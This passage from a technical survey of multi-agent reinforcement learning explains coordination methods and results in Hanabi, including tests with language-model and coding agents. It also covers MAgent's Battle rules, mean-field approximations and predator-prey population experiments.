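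OBL needs a simulator that can start from imagined positions, and training one level after another takes a lot of computation. It was also much less successful in Yokai, where fourth-level agents averaged 4.5 when playing with themselves and 2.8 when paired with agents from other training runs. Hayler and colleagues also point out that OBL agents ignore any convention they and their partner have developed during a game, because they interpret what happened earlier through the fixed policy.

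### Entropy regularisation

Forkel and colleagues found that a much simpler change can have a similar effect. *Entropy* measures how random a policy is:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Many reinforcement learning programs add a small entropy bonus to keep agents exploring. Forkel and colleagues made it much larger and showed that a large enough bonus leads separate training runs to policies that treat interchangeable labels alike.

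A game with two levers shows why. Two players each choose a lever and earn 1 point if they match. If the bonus has weight $\alpha$, the best response to a partner is to choose each lever with probability proportional to $e^{v/\alpha}$, where $v$ is that lever's expected reward. If the partner happens to choose the left lever 60% of the time, left is worth 0.6 and right 0.4. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the best response is to choose left 88% of the time. This gives the partner a stronger reason to choose left, and the chance preference becomes a convention. With $\alpha$ = 1, the best response is to choose left only 55% of the time, so the preference fades until both levers are equally likely.

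The drawback in this example is that the two players end up choosing at random and match only half the time. A strong bonus works well when good actions are clearly better than the alternatives. In Hanabi, for example, playing a card that is known to fit is usually clearly better than doing anything else. Forkel and colleagues also showed that in some games, a bonus strong enough to guarantee compatible policies makes those policies perform poorly.

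In two-player Hanabi, IPPO agents trained with high entropy scored almost as well with partners from other training runs (24.43 on average) as with themselves (24.48). These scores are slightly better than those of either version of OBL, and the agents needed neither a list of symmetries nor a special simulator. In Yokai they averaged 7.5 with themselves and 4.1 across runs, so the method closed less than half the gap there.

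### Human-like test partners

Pairing agents from different training runs is a weak test of whether an agent can play with people, because the partners all use the same training method. Researchers call the broader problem, in which partners may have learned in completely different ways, *ad hoc teamwork*. Several earlier papers tested Hanabi agents with people or with programs trained on human games, but the data and programs were private, so other researchers couldn't repeat the tests.

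In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a shared test. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi online. The players all used the *H-group conventions*, a collection of strategies that people learn gradually and combine in different ways.

The researchers used these games to train four human-like bots, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Training began with *behavioural cloning*, in which a neural network learns to predict what a person did in each position. The clones were brittle. In three-player games with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives about 71% of the time, probably because one odd move could lead to positions unlike any in the data. The researchers therefore trained the clones further through self-play, with a penalty for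 departing from the way the original clone played:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{bot}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the bot gives every action the same probability as the clone does, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. The weight $\lambda$ sets how closely the bot must stick to human habits. After this training, the three-player bots lost all their lives in about 0.3% of games. The two-player bots averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points in self-play.

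The bots still resembled people by several measures. In games they hadn't trained on, the two-player bots' top-ranked action matched the human player's 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones. The bots gave hints about as often as people did and had similar information about the cards they played. But Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the bots with human players, a test they call the ultimate validation.

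Researchers can train agents on 3,079 of the human games, which are public. The remaining games and the bots are private. A team registers its experiment, connects its agent to the bots through a server, and gets one run of 1,000 games. This makes it hard to tune an agent to the bots' particular habits.

The table gives the first results for two players. A "best response to a clone" is an agent trained with a clone as its partner. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a varied population of partners, here 144 saved versions of 36 self-play agents.

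| Method | Human games used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL, fourth level | none | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| IPPO | none | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | none | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 | 0 |
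| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

OBL ranked first, although it was trained without any human games. Its conventions develop from the literal meaning of hints, and people's may too, which would explain some of the overlap between them. Other-Play's median score is 5 points above its mean, so it probably did well in most games and lost all its lives in many of the others.

The amount of human data made a large difference. An agent trained as the best response to a clone of the full dataset averaged 22.59, while the same approach with 1,858 games averaged 19.41. An agent that ignored the smaller dataset did better than that, so current methods evidently get less out of a small dataset than they could.

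The challenge also has an optional second part, in which agents predict what people did in unseen games. The plain clone predicted best of all the methods trained on the released games, with an error (cross-entropy) of 0.86, compared with 1.33 for OBL, but it came last as a partner. Playing well with people takes more than predicting their next move, because a partner also has to cope with unusual situations.

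DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, chose its moves from a written description of the game. Adding a description of the human conventions raised its two-player score by 4.5 points. In three-player games, it ranked first both with the conventions, averaging 14.62, and without them, averaging 14.38, but there was no OBL agent in the comparison. It played only 100 games in each test because of the cost, so its averages are less certain than the other agents'.

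### One agent for any number of players

Changing the number of players can disrupt an agent as much as changing its partner. Most Hanabi agents receive the state of the game as a long string of ones and zeros and choose from a numbered list of actions. An extra player adds a new hand and new possible hints, which changes the length of both the string and the list, so a network trained for two players can't process a three-player game.

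Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* by describing the game in words. Their agent, R3D2, reads a short text that lists the remaining tokens, the stacks, the other players' hands and the information it has about its own. An extra player only adds a few lines to this text. Actions are also text, such as "reveal blue 2" for telling player 2 which of their cards are blue.

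A language model turns the description of the game into a vector $f(s)$ and each possible action into a vector $g(a)$. The estimated value of an action is their inner product:

$$Q(s,a) = f(s)^\top g(a)$$

The network can therefore evaluate any number of actions, including hints to a player who wasn't there during training, but it has to process each action separately.

R3D2 learns only through self-play, and a single agent can train on games with two to five players. Sudhakar and colleagues report that it was the first agent to play every version of the game, and that it cooperated with agents trained by quite different algorithms. Agents trained for different numbers of players could also play together. The design loses some of the performance that comes from specialising in one version. The results also suggest that private conventions come partly from how the game is presented to an agent,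 since R3D2 has no rule against forming them.

### Language models in minimal games

General-purpose language models are trained on a great deal of text about games, often including Hanabi, which could give independently developed agents some common ground. In January 2026, Ramesh and colleagues published tests in which different language models played full Hanabi together. According to Hayler and colleagues, stronger models did better, and the best averaged around 15 points, well below the 20 or more that experienced people score. The models fell short even though a program worked out the logical consequences of hints for them and teams kept the points they had scored in lost games.

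A language model can score low in full Hanabi because it misunderstands its partner, plans badly or loses track of the cards, and the score doesn't show which. Hayler and colleagues therefore tested language models on nine small games, including Cat and Dog, each of which isolates one coordination problem. They used *text agents*, which read a description of the game and choose each action as they play, and *code agents*, which read the description once and write a program that plays both roles. In the prompts, they told the agents that their partners would be independently developed and asked them to do as well as possible with those partners.

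In Cat and Dog, ending the game immediately scores 1. Programs written by code agents using five models from late 2025 averaged 9.75 in self-play, 2.41 with programs from other runs of the same model, and −0.51 with programs from other models.

The agents' written reasoning shows how this happened. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Ana, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention, but chose "on" for cat, reasoning that the first option usually goes with the first label. GPT-5.2, playing Ben, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Gemini aimed to avoid the 5-point penalty for removing the wall, and GPT-5.2 didn't consider passing. Code agents often relied on alphabetical order, which doesn't determine a single convention either. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", pairing cat with "on", although "off" comes first alphabetically. Others treated off and on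 as 0 and 1 and paired cat with "off". In German, the order of the animals is reversed, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

Stronger models weren't reliably better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking always turned on the light, whichever animal it saw. Hayler and colleagues later tested three newer models in Ana's role and varied how much they reasoned before acting. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at the lowest reasoning setting but did so 74% of the time at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at the highest setting, although the older GPT-5.2 had done so about 75% of the time.

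Text agents did much better when they could learn from experience. In a version with ten rounds and neutral labels, always revealing the answer earns 50 points and a perfect convention earns up to 100. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. The agents could build a convention once they had seen how their partner responded, but they were bad at recognising that they didn't have one yet.

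The researchers also added a short principle to the prompt, telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions and divisions of roles. Text agents then removed the wall every time in Cat and Dog. But in the ten-round version, their scores fell to 50 because they kept choosing the safe option and never formed a convention.

Finally, text agents played a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three numbers, one life, three hint tokens and a maximum score of 9. They scored well below the 7.7 that IPPO agents trained with high entropy achieve, and the written principle didn't help, though each pairing played only ten games. In a typical failure, the player receiving a hint assumed that every hinted card was meant to be played, but the player giving it had not intended that rule. This is the same mistake as in Cat and Dog.

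### Coding agents with human conventions

Chirra and colleagues came to a more optimistic conclusion in the same month. They also had language models write programs, but used newer models and ran them as coding agents. Each agent had two hours, a workspace and a graphics processor to write a program, test it in games with a copy of itself, and revise it based on the results. The agent never saw programs from other runs, and each run's prompt was worded differently so that agents couldn't agree just because they had read the same wording. The finished program played without further help from the language model. Each model produced six programs, and every pairing played 1,024 games.

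In some runs, the agents also received the first level of the H-group conventions in writing, which tell players how to interpret hints. A player's *chop*, the oldest card that no hint has touched, is the next card they will discard. A hint that touches the chop may be a warning to keep that card. Otherwise, the hint usually means that the newest card it has just touched is one to play. Suppose the red, green and blue stacks have reached 3, yellow has reached 4 and purple 2. Ana tells Ben that his second-oldest card, which isn't his chop, is a 4. He can conclude that it is the red, green or blue 4, since those are the only 4s the team can play.

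The researchers tested these programs with the two-player human-like bots from the 2025 challenge and the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow the same conventions. The Will-Hanabi bot averages 21.05 when playing with itself. The table gives mean scores for two-player games, counting lost games as zero.

| Program | With itself | With other runs | Human-like bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
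|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| OBL, fourth level | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| OBL, sixth level | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
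| Hybrid (Astra) | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid (Fable) | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Cross-play scores between training runs can be misleading. The high-entropy agents scored best with other runs but did slightly worse than ordinary IPPO agents with the human-like bots, because they had all learned compatible conventions that people don't use. In three-player games, even ordinary IPPO agents averaged 24.59 with other runs but only 7.18 with the Will-Hanabi bot.

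When Claude Fable 5.1 had written conventions, its programs averaged 20.25 with the Will-Hanabi bot, almost as much as the bot scores with itself. No earlier method in the table reached 6, but the comparison is partly unfair because those methods did not have the conventions. Even without written conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87. The model may have been drawing on what it had already read, since the models tested could recall more than 80% of the first-level conventions when asked. They were worse at applying the conventions, and got between 42% and 75% of the worked examples right.

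The conventions gave no clear advantage with the human-like bots. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell by 1.2 points and GPT-6 Astra's rose by 0.9. With only six programs in each group, either change could be due to chance. The people whose games trained those bots mixed techniques from different levels, so a program that knows only the first level may misread some of the bots' hints.

Written conventions can even lower scores if a model can't implement them. Programs written by GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, averaged 13.82 in self-play without the conventions and 1.54 with them.

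Even the best of these programs scored about three points below the strongest learning agents, both in self-play and when paired across their own runs. Chirra and colleagues suspect it is hard to write explicit code that draws the right conclusions from a long series of moves. A neural network with memory can learn to do this from billions of turns of practice, but it cannot directly read a rulebook.

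Their hybrid method combines the two. A neural network trains through self-play with high entropy, and an extra term penalises it for giving a low probability to the action $a_{\text{code}}$ that the written program would choose:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hybrid}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a_{\text{code}} \mid h)\right], \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

The penalty is about 0.14 if the network gives that action a probability of 50%, and about 0.92 if it gives it 1%. The program thus steers the network towards human conventions, and self-play teaches it to use them well. The hybrids nearly matched the best learning agents in self-play and in games between agents from different training runs, and had the highest scores with both kinds of bot. They also did better with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with itself. With five players, however, GPT-6 Astra's program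 averaged 20.91 with the Will-Hanabi bot, while its hybrid averaged 20.03.

These are results with bots, and Chirra and colleagues caution that they aren't evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

### Why the two papers disagree

The two papers seem to disagree about whether language models can coordinate with strangers, but they differ in what the models could do before playing. Hayler and colleagues asked for a finished program in one step. Chirra and colleagues repeated their own tests with one-step programs to see how much the coding tools mattered. In Hanabi, without written conventions, one-step programs by GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 6.98 when programs from different runs played together, and two hours of testing and revision raised this to 13.19. The score rose from 15.66 to 18.74 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 18.91 to 19.43 for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the three.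 Better models therefore account for much of the improvement in Hanabi, and revision helps weaker models more.

Access to the tools wasn't enough on its own. The first program GPT-6 Astra submitted for testing, before it had any feedback, averaged 15.97 between runs, worse than its one-step programs.

The games also reward different things. In Cat and Dog, an agent can do well with a stranger only by noticing that they share no convention and giving up some reward to be certain. Hanabi's hints have a literal meaning that every player understands, so an agent can score reasonably well by using that information carefully, which it can practise alone. The runs with written conventions removed the hardest part of the problem, because the agents knew which conventions their partners would follow.

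GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both papers, nearly always gambled on the light when it played Cat and Dog as a text agent, but the programs it wrote for full Hanabi averaged 18.74 when paired with programs from other runs. Success in the larger game evidently doesn't guarantee the right choice in the smaller one. Neither paper tested Cat and Dog programs written by the newest coding agents. Such a test would show more directly whether these agents can recognise that a convention is missing.

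## How MAgent simulates large populations

In MAgent, an agent may share the map with hundreds of others, most of them out of sight, whereas a Hanabi player has at most four partners and can try to work out what each of them knows. Each agent in MAgent also receives its own rewards, so it has no team score to maximise.

Zheng and colleagues no longer maintain the original software. The Farama Foundation maintains a successor, MAgent2. *MAgent2 Documentation* (2022) lists six games, including versions of the three from 2017.

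### The grid and its agents

A MAgent world is a square grid, and in MAgent2 each square contains an agent, a wall or nothing, according to the Farama Foundation's *GridWorld*. Agents in the original version could move, turn or attack. In MAgent2, an agent can either move or attack in each step, so it can't attack while retreating.

Each agent sees a box of squares around itself. In Battle, the box is 13×13 squares and covers about 8% of the standard 45×45 map. The agent receives five layers of information about the box: walls, teammates, teammates' health, enemies and enemies' health. The Farama Foundation's *Key Concepts* also describes an optional minimap, which shows the agent's position and roughly how many members of each team are in each part of the map. Without the minimap, a distant agent has no direct way to tell where the fighting is.

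Designers set rewards by writing rules, each of which describes an event with an expression that is either true or false. Whenever the expression is true, the agents involved receive a reward. In the game Pursuit, for example, a predator gains a reward when it attacks a prey, and the prey receives a penalty. Rules can include "and", "or" and "not", so a designer could encourage cooperation by rewarding two predators only if they both attack the same prey.

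### What "one million agents" means

Zheng and colleagues wrote that MAgent "can host up to one million agents on a single GPU server". This is possible because the agents share parameters, so the network doesn't have to grow with the population, and because the network can still tell them apart. Training learns a short list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each agent's identity number, and the network receives this embedding along with the agent's view.

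The claim means that one machine can hold a million agents and run them with shared networks. Zheng and colleagues didn't report how fast such a simulation ran, how long training took or how well a million agents learned to play. Battle, the only game whose size they gave, had hundreds of agents in each army.

Zheng and colleagues' paper accompanied a live demonstration at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where visitors could explore the grid and control several agents. They built three learning algorithms into MAgent and said that a version of Q-learning worked best, but they included no table of scores and gave no figures for this comparison.

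### Pursuit, Gathering and Battle

The demonstration had three games, each with a different mix of cooperation and competition.

In Pursuit, predators learned to work with nearby teammates to surround their prey. Once the prey was trapped, they could attack it and collect a reward at every step. They got no reward for helping each other, but a predator that blocked an escape route could also attack the trapped prey, so individual rewards were enough to produce cooperation.

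In Gathering, agents earn rewards by eating from a limited food supply, and they can kill each other to keep more of it. After training, they rushed to the food first, but when two agents came close, each tried to kill the other.

In Battle, two armies try to wipe each other out. Zheng and colleagues trained them through self-play and reported that they learned to encircle their opponents and use guerrilla tactics.

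The researchers were describing what they saw on the screen. They didn't count how often armies encircled each other or test whether encirclement helped an army win. Their abstract also mentions languages, leadership and altruism as possible topics of study in such populations, but none of these appears in their accounts of the three games.

### How long a kill takes in Battle

MAgent2's version of Battle has 162 agents, 81 on each side. Each agent has 21 possible actions: do nothing, move to one of the 12 nearest squares, or attack one of the eight surrounding squares. Attacks on teammates have no effect. The game ends when one team is dead or after 1,000 steps.

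According to the Farama Foundation's *Battle*, agents have 10 hit points, lose 2 per attack and recover 0.1 per step. If damage comes first in each step and survivors then recover, a single attacker reduces its target to 8.1 hit points after one step, then to 6.2, 4.3, 2.4 and 0.5, and kills it on the sixth attack instead of the fifth, as it would without recovery.

Three attackers do 6 damage in the first step. The target recovers to 4.1 hit points and dies in the second step. If recovery came before damage, a single attacker would still need six steps to kill the target, and three attackers would still need two.

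| Attackers | Steps to kill | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Three attackers need as many attacks in total as one, but they give the target much less time to fight back. If a lone attacker's target returns every attack, both agents die on the sixth step. Against three attackers, the target can strike at most twice, for 4 damage. A slow attack also gives the target more chances to escape, although an agent needs 20 steps to recover from a single hit.

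### When individual rewards hurt the team

An agent in Battle receives 5 points for killing an opponent and 0.2 for attacking one. It loses 0.1 for every attack, 0.1 for dying and 0.005 at every step. An attack that hits an opponent without killing it therefore earns a net 0.095 points.

These rewards often suit the team, since armies win by killing enemies. But suppose a decoy draws two enemies towards its teammates and dies, and the teammates then kill both. The team gains about 10 points from the kills, while the decoy loses 0.1 for dying and can't earn anything more. Training with a shared reward could reinforce the decoy's behaviour, but training with individual rewards teaches it to avoid doing that again. The Farama Foundation likewise says coordination in Battle is difficult because agents aren't rewarded for how well their neighbours do.

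The penalty for dying is also very small. An agent that kills one enemy and then dies gains 4.9 points, although the exchange gives its team no advantage. An army that kills 60 enemies before losing all 81 of its own agents loses the battle but collects about 292 points from kills and deaths. As with SMAC's shaped reward, a high total doesn't necessarily mean a high win rate.

Individual rewards make credit assignment easier because an agent receives 0.2 points when its attack hits an enemy and can learn directly from that reward.

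### From many neighbours to one average

The value of an agent's action depends on what the agents around it do. Ten neighbours with 21 actions each can act in nearly 17 trillion combinations, far too many to learn about separately. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing all these interactions with a single interaction between the agent and its average neighbour. This is called the *mean-field approximation*, after a method in physics.

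The first step is to assume that the value can be split into pairs. Let $Q_j(\mathbf{a})$ be the value to agent $j$ of the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in the current state, and let $q_j(a_j, a_k)$ be the value of its own action paired with that of one neighbour $k$. If agent $j$ has $n$ neighbours, its value is the average over the $n$ pairs:

$$Q_j(\mathbf{a}) = \frac{q_j(a_j,a_1) + \dots + q_j(a_j,a_n)}{n}$$

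The next step is to write each neighbour's action as a list with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. The average of these lists, $\bar a$, gives the share of neighbours taking each action. With four neighbours, two attacking, one moving and one waiting, $\bar a$ is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Each neighbour's action is then the average plus a deviation:

$$a_k = \bar a + \delta_k, \qquad \sum_k \delta_k = 0$$

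The deviations add up to zero because they are measured from the mean. Expanding each pairwise value around $\bar a$ with Taylor's theorem gives

$$Q_j(\mathbf{a}) = q_j(a_j,\bar a) + \nabla q_j \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \delta_k + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_k R_k$$

where $\nabla q_j$ measures how the value changes as the neighbours' average action changes. The middle term is zero because the deviations cancel out. The remainders $R_k$ depend on how sharply the value function curves, and Yang and colleagues argue that they are small and tend to cancel when the neighbours are similar. Leaving them out gives the approximation:

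$$Q_j(\mathbf{a}) \approx q_j(a_j,\bar a)$$

If an attacking neighbour is worth 2 to the agent, a moving one −1 and a waiting one 0, averaging the four pairs gives (2 + 2 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. Using the average action also gives 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, so it loses no accuracy in this case.

The first step causes the more serious loss because it treats all neighbours alike and ignores combinations. In Battle, a third attacker may be valuable only because two others are already attacking the same enemy. A neural network that receives $\bar a$ can recover some of this by learning that the value rises steeply when many neighbours attack, but the average doesn't show which neighbours are attacking or which enemies they target.

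Each agent's best action depends on its neighbours' actions, which in turn depend on its own. To handle this circularity, the algorithm starts from the previous average of the neighbours' actions. Agents choose their actions in response to that average, their choices produce a new average, and the process repeats. Yang and colleagues proved that the learned values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. The proof assumes that every intermediate game during training has a particular kind of equilibrium. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, though learning converged without it in their experiments.

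### The 2018 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the idea in Battle with 64 agents on each side. They compared two mean-field algorithms, MF-Q and MF-AC, with versions that ignored the neighbours' actions. MF-Q is a form of Q-learning, while MF-AC trains a policy and a value network together, as MAPPO does. Each algorithm trained for 2,000 rounds of self-play, and the trained armies then fought each other for another 2,000 rounds.

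MF-Q did best, but independent Q-learning did far better than MF-AC, so using the average didn't make up for a less suitable learning method. The ranking was the same in tests with 8, 144 and 256 agents.

These results are good evidence that information about neighbours' actions helps in Battle, but it is less clear how much the averaging itself contributed. The independent learners had no such information, so another way of summarising the neighbours' actions might have helped them just as much.

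The benefit of averaging was more obvious in a simpler game, in which each agent picks a number from 0 to 9 and the group tries to bring the total close to 400. All the methods did well with 100 agents. With 500 or 1,000, only the mean-field methods learned anything useful, because the other agents' random exploration obscured the effect of any one agent's choice. The game is ideal for a mean-field method because the reward depends only on the total.

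Results in Battle are also hard to compare across papers. For example, *SEA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used 121 agents on each side and a map of 80 by 80 squares, which made the agents less than half as densely packed as in the standard MAgent2 game.

### Planning for 10,000 agents

More recent work has used the same approximation with much larger teams. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) trained agents *offline*, meaning that they learned from recordings of earlier games and couldn't practise in the game themselves.

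The method uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model that starts with random noise and gradually refines it, to generate a 100-step plan for each agent. The model begins with about $\sqrt{N}$ plans for $N$ agents, or about 100 plans for 10,000 agents. It then copies and varies these plans until every agent has one, and refines them using information about what the whole team is doing. Each agent carries out only the first action of its plan before the model plans again.

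The recordings came from agents trained with MF-Q. "Expert" recordings used fully trained agents, and "medium" recordings used agents halfway through training. The table shows scores in Battle, scaled so that random play scores 0 and the expert agents score 100.

| Method | 1,000 agents, expert | 1,000 agents, medium | 10,000 agents, expert | 10,000 agents, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-Field Diffuser | 84.2 | 75.8 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
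| Other mean-field diffusion method | 78.6 | 68.4 | 80.2 | 71.2 |
| Offline MF-Q | 72.3 | 62.1 | 73.5 | 63.8 |
| Separate plan for each agent | 61.4 | 49.8 | 59.3 | 47.2 |
| One joint plan for all agents | 52.1 | 37.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

Planning jointly for all agents failed with 10,000 agents. The full model didn't fit in memory, so the researchers had to divide the agents into blocks of 32. Mean-Field Diffuser did much better, and its score depended heavily on information about the rest of the team. When Li and colleagues removed the part of the model that lets agents' plans influence each other, its score with 1,000 agents and medium recordings fell from 75.8 to 53.1.

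Even so, Mean-Field Diffuser scored below 100 in Battle after learning from the experts' own games, so it didn't match the agents it learned from. Its higher scores with 10,000 agents are relative to experts trained at that size, so they would rise if the experts became weaker in larger populations, even if Mean-Field Diffuser played no better. The scores also measure reward, which in Battle can differ a good deal from winning.

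Adding agents may not make each agent's decisions much harder. The standard map has only 2,025 squares, so a game with 10,000 agents needs a larger one. If the map grows in proportion to the population, each agent still has about the same number of neighbours.

Li and colleagues also proved that the mean-field approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 would cut that part of the error by about two-thirds. This result assumes that agents are interchangeable. The two armies in Battle have opposing goals, so the researchers applied the method to each team separately and treated the other team as part of the environment.

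### What an average hides

Two situations can have the same average but call for different actions. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent with four neighbours chooses "up" or "down". It earns 2 points if it matches both its left and top neighbours, and loses 2 if it matches both its right and bottom neighbours.

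| Situation | Left and top | Right and bottom | Average | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up | down | half up | up |
| B | down | up | half up | down |

An agent that sees only the average can't tell these situations apart. Suppose it meets situation A twice and then B, and after each round it moves its estimate of each action's value a tenth of the way towards that action's latest reward. It then values "up" at 0.142 and "down" at −0.142, so it still prefers "up" in situation B, where that choice loses 2 points. If the agent keeps one average for the left and top neighbours and another for the right and bottom ones, it can learn the correct choice for each situation.

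Rare but influential agents cause a similar problem. Imagine a soldier with 20 enemy neighbours: 19 ordinary soldiers and one artillery unit that could kill it with a single shot. If four of the 20 are attacking, the average shows 20% attacking, whether or not the artillery is one of them. The soldier should take cover if the artillery is attacking, but might do better to fight on otherwise. It may see the artillery nearby, but it can't tell from the average whether the artillery is attacking. With 1,000 neighbours, the artillery's choice would change the average by only 0.1 percentage points, although its shot would be just as deadly.

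Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues proposed sorting agents into types and keeping a separate average for each. They also derived a limit on how far agents' actions typically differ from the average used to represent them. For two types with $K_1$ and $K_2$ members in a population of $N$, a single average gives

$$\text{average deviation} \leq \frac{K_1}{N}(\epsilon_1 + \alpha_1) + \frac{K_2}{N}(\epsilon_2 + \alpha_2)$$

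Here $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ limit the variation within each type, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ measure how far each type's average is from the overall average. Using a separate average for each type removes the $\alpha$ terms. The formula weights each type by its share of the population, so a single artillery unit among 1,000 soldiers adds very little to the average deviation. A small average deviation therefore doesn't rule out one unusual agent deciding the outcome.

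The researchers tested their method in a MAgent battle between four teams of 72 agents. Each team trained with a different algorithm and received the largest rewards for killing members of one particular opposing team. The team with separate averages won 60% of 1,000 games, compared with the 25% expected if all four teams were equally good.

Part of that lead may have come from the set-up, because the winning team's most valuable targets belonged to the team using MF-AC, the weakest algorithm in training. In another game, with two groups of predators and two of prey, the researchers rotated the algorithms between groups. The method with separate averages still won most often, but by a smaller margin. That game was also harder because agents had to infer each other's types by grouping together those with similar recent actions.

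Using more types makes the averages more accurate but requires more computation. If every agent has its own type, the method considers each agent separately, which the approximation was meant to avoid. Someone also has to identify the types that matter, and a rare type may be hard to recognise from a few examples of its behaviour.

### Predators, prey and population cycles

Battle begins with a fixed number of agents, and none are added later. *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017), which three of MAgent's developers also worked on, used a simulation with births and deaths to test whether learning agents would produce the population cycles that biologists see in nature.

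Only the predators learn, and they share a small neural network. Each has an identity embedding of five numbers. They can move, turn, stand still, and join or leave a group. Hunting in a group makes it easier to catch prey, but the members divide the food equally. If several groups go after the same prey, the largest one gets it.

The designers also set the rules for birth and death. A predator starts with a health of 1 and loses 0.01 per step, so it starves after 100 steps without food. Eating restores its health. Offspring of both species appear at random positions, and the designers fix the prey's birth rate.

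The researchers started with 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a map of 1,000 by 1,000 squares. The two populations then rose and fell in repeated cycles. When prey were plentiful, the predators multiplied and ate more of them. Prey then became scarce and the number of predators fell, which allowed the prey to recover.

This resembles the Lotka–Volterra model from population biology. If $p$ is the number of prey and $q$ the number of predators, the model says that

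$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \alpha p - \beta pq, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = \delta pq - \gamma q$$

Prey multiply at rate $\alpha$, and predators die at rate $\gamma$ when they have no food. The terms with $pq$ describe encounters between predators and prey, which reduce the prey population and increase the predator population. In this model, the predator population peaks a quarter of a cycle after the prey population, and the researchers reported the same delay in their simulation.

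Much of this result follows from the rules of the simulation. The designers gave prey a fixed birth rate, which corresponds to $\alpha$, and made predators starve without food, which corresponds to $\gamma$. When the researchers fitted the model to their results, they roughly recovered the birth rates they had set. They estimated $\alpha$ as 0.0067 in a run where the birth rate was 0.006, and as 0.0086 where it was 0.01. The rules also ensured that catching prey reduced the prey population and kept predators alive.

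The rules left open how well the predators would hunt. To test the role of learning, the researchers moved predators trained with the lower birth rate to the world with the higher one. The cycles continued if the predators could keep learning, but if learning was switched off, the predators died out and the number of prey grew rapidly. The researchers think this happened because prey filled so much of the map that predators could hardly form groups.

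The researchers concluded that individual intelligence was essential to the cycles. The test shows that these predators needed to adapt to the new conditions. But the Lotka–Volterra equations produce cycles without any learning, and the researchers didn't try a simple hunting rule that worked at both birth rates. A more cautious reading is that learning kept the predators good enough at hunting to survive, and the designed birth and death rules produced the cycles.

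The population of more than a million agents comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers gave two million predators eternal life to keep their number fixed. They alternately supplied the predators with "sheep", which could be caught only in groups, and "rabbits", which a predator could catch alone. The share of predators in groups fell to nearly zero after each delivery of rabbits and rose sharply after each delivery of sheep. A run with 10,000 predators showed the same pattern. This is evidence that a very large population with a shared network can adjust its behaviour when the food supply changes. Because no predators were born or died, the experiment provides no evidence about population cycles at that scale.

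## Scale and interaction rules compared

MAgent can hold a million agents, while SMAC has at most 27 learners and Hanabi at most five. These numbers are a poor measure of difficulty, because a large population can be fairly simple to train, and two Hanabi players who have never played together can be very hard to coordinate.

The table compares the rules. The MAgent column describes the standard version of Battle, and other MAgent games differ.

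| | SMAC | Hanabi | MAgent (Battle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agents | 2 to 27 | 2 to 5 | 162 |
| Distinct policies | Usually one network for the team | Usually one in self-play, two or more in cross-play | Usually one network per army, or one for both |
| Actions | 7 to 70 per agent; all act at once | Up to 20 with two players, 48 with five; one player acts at a time | 21 per agent; all act at once |
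| Observation | Units within nine squares | Everyone's cards except one's own, the stacks and past hints | A box of 13×13 squares |
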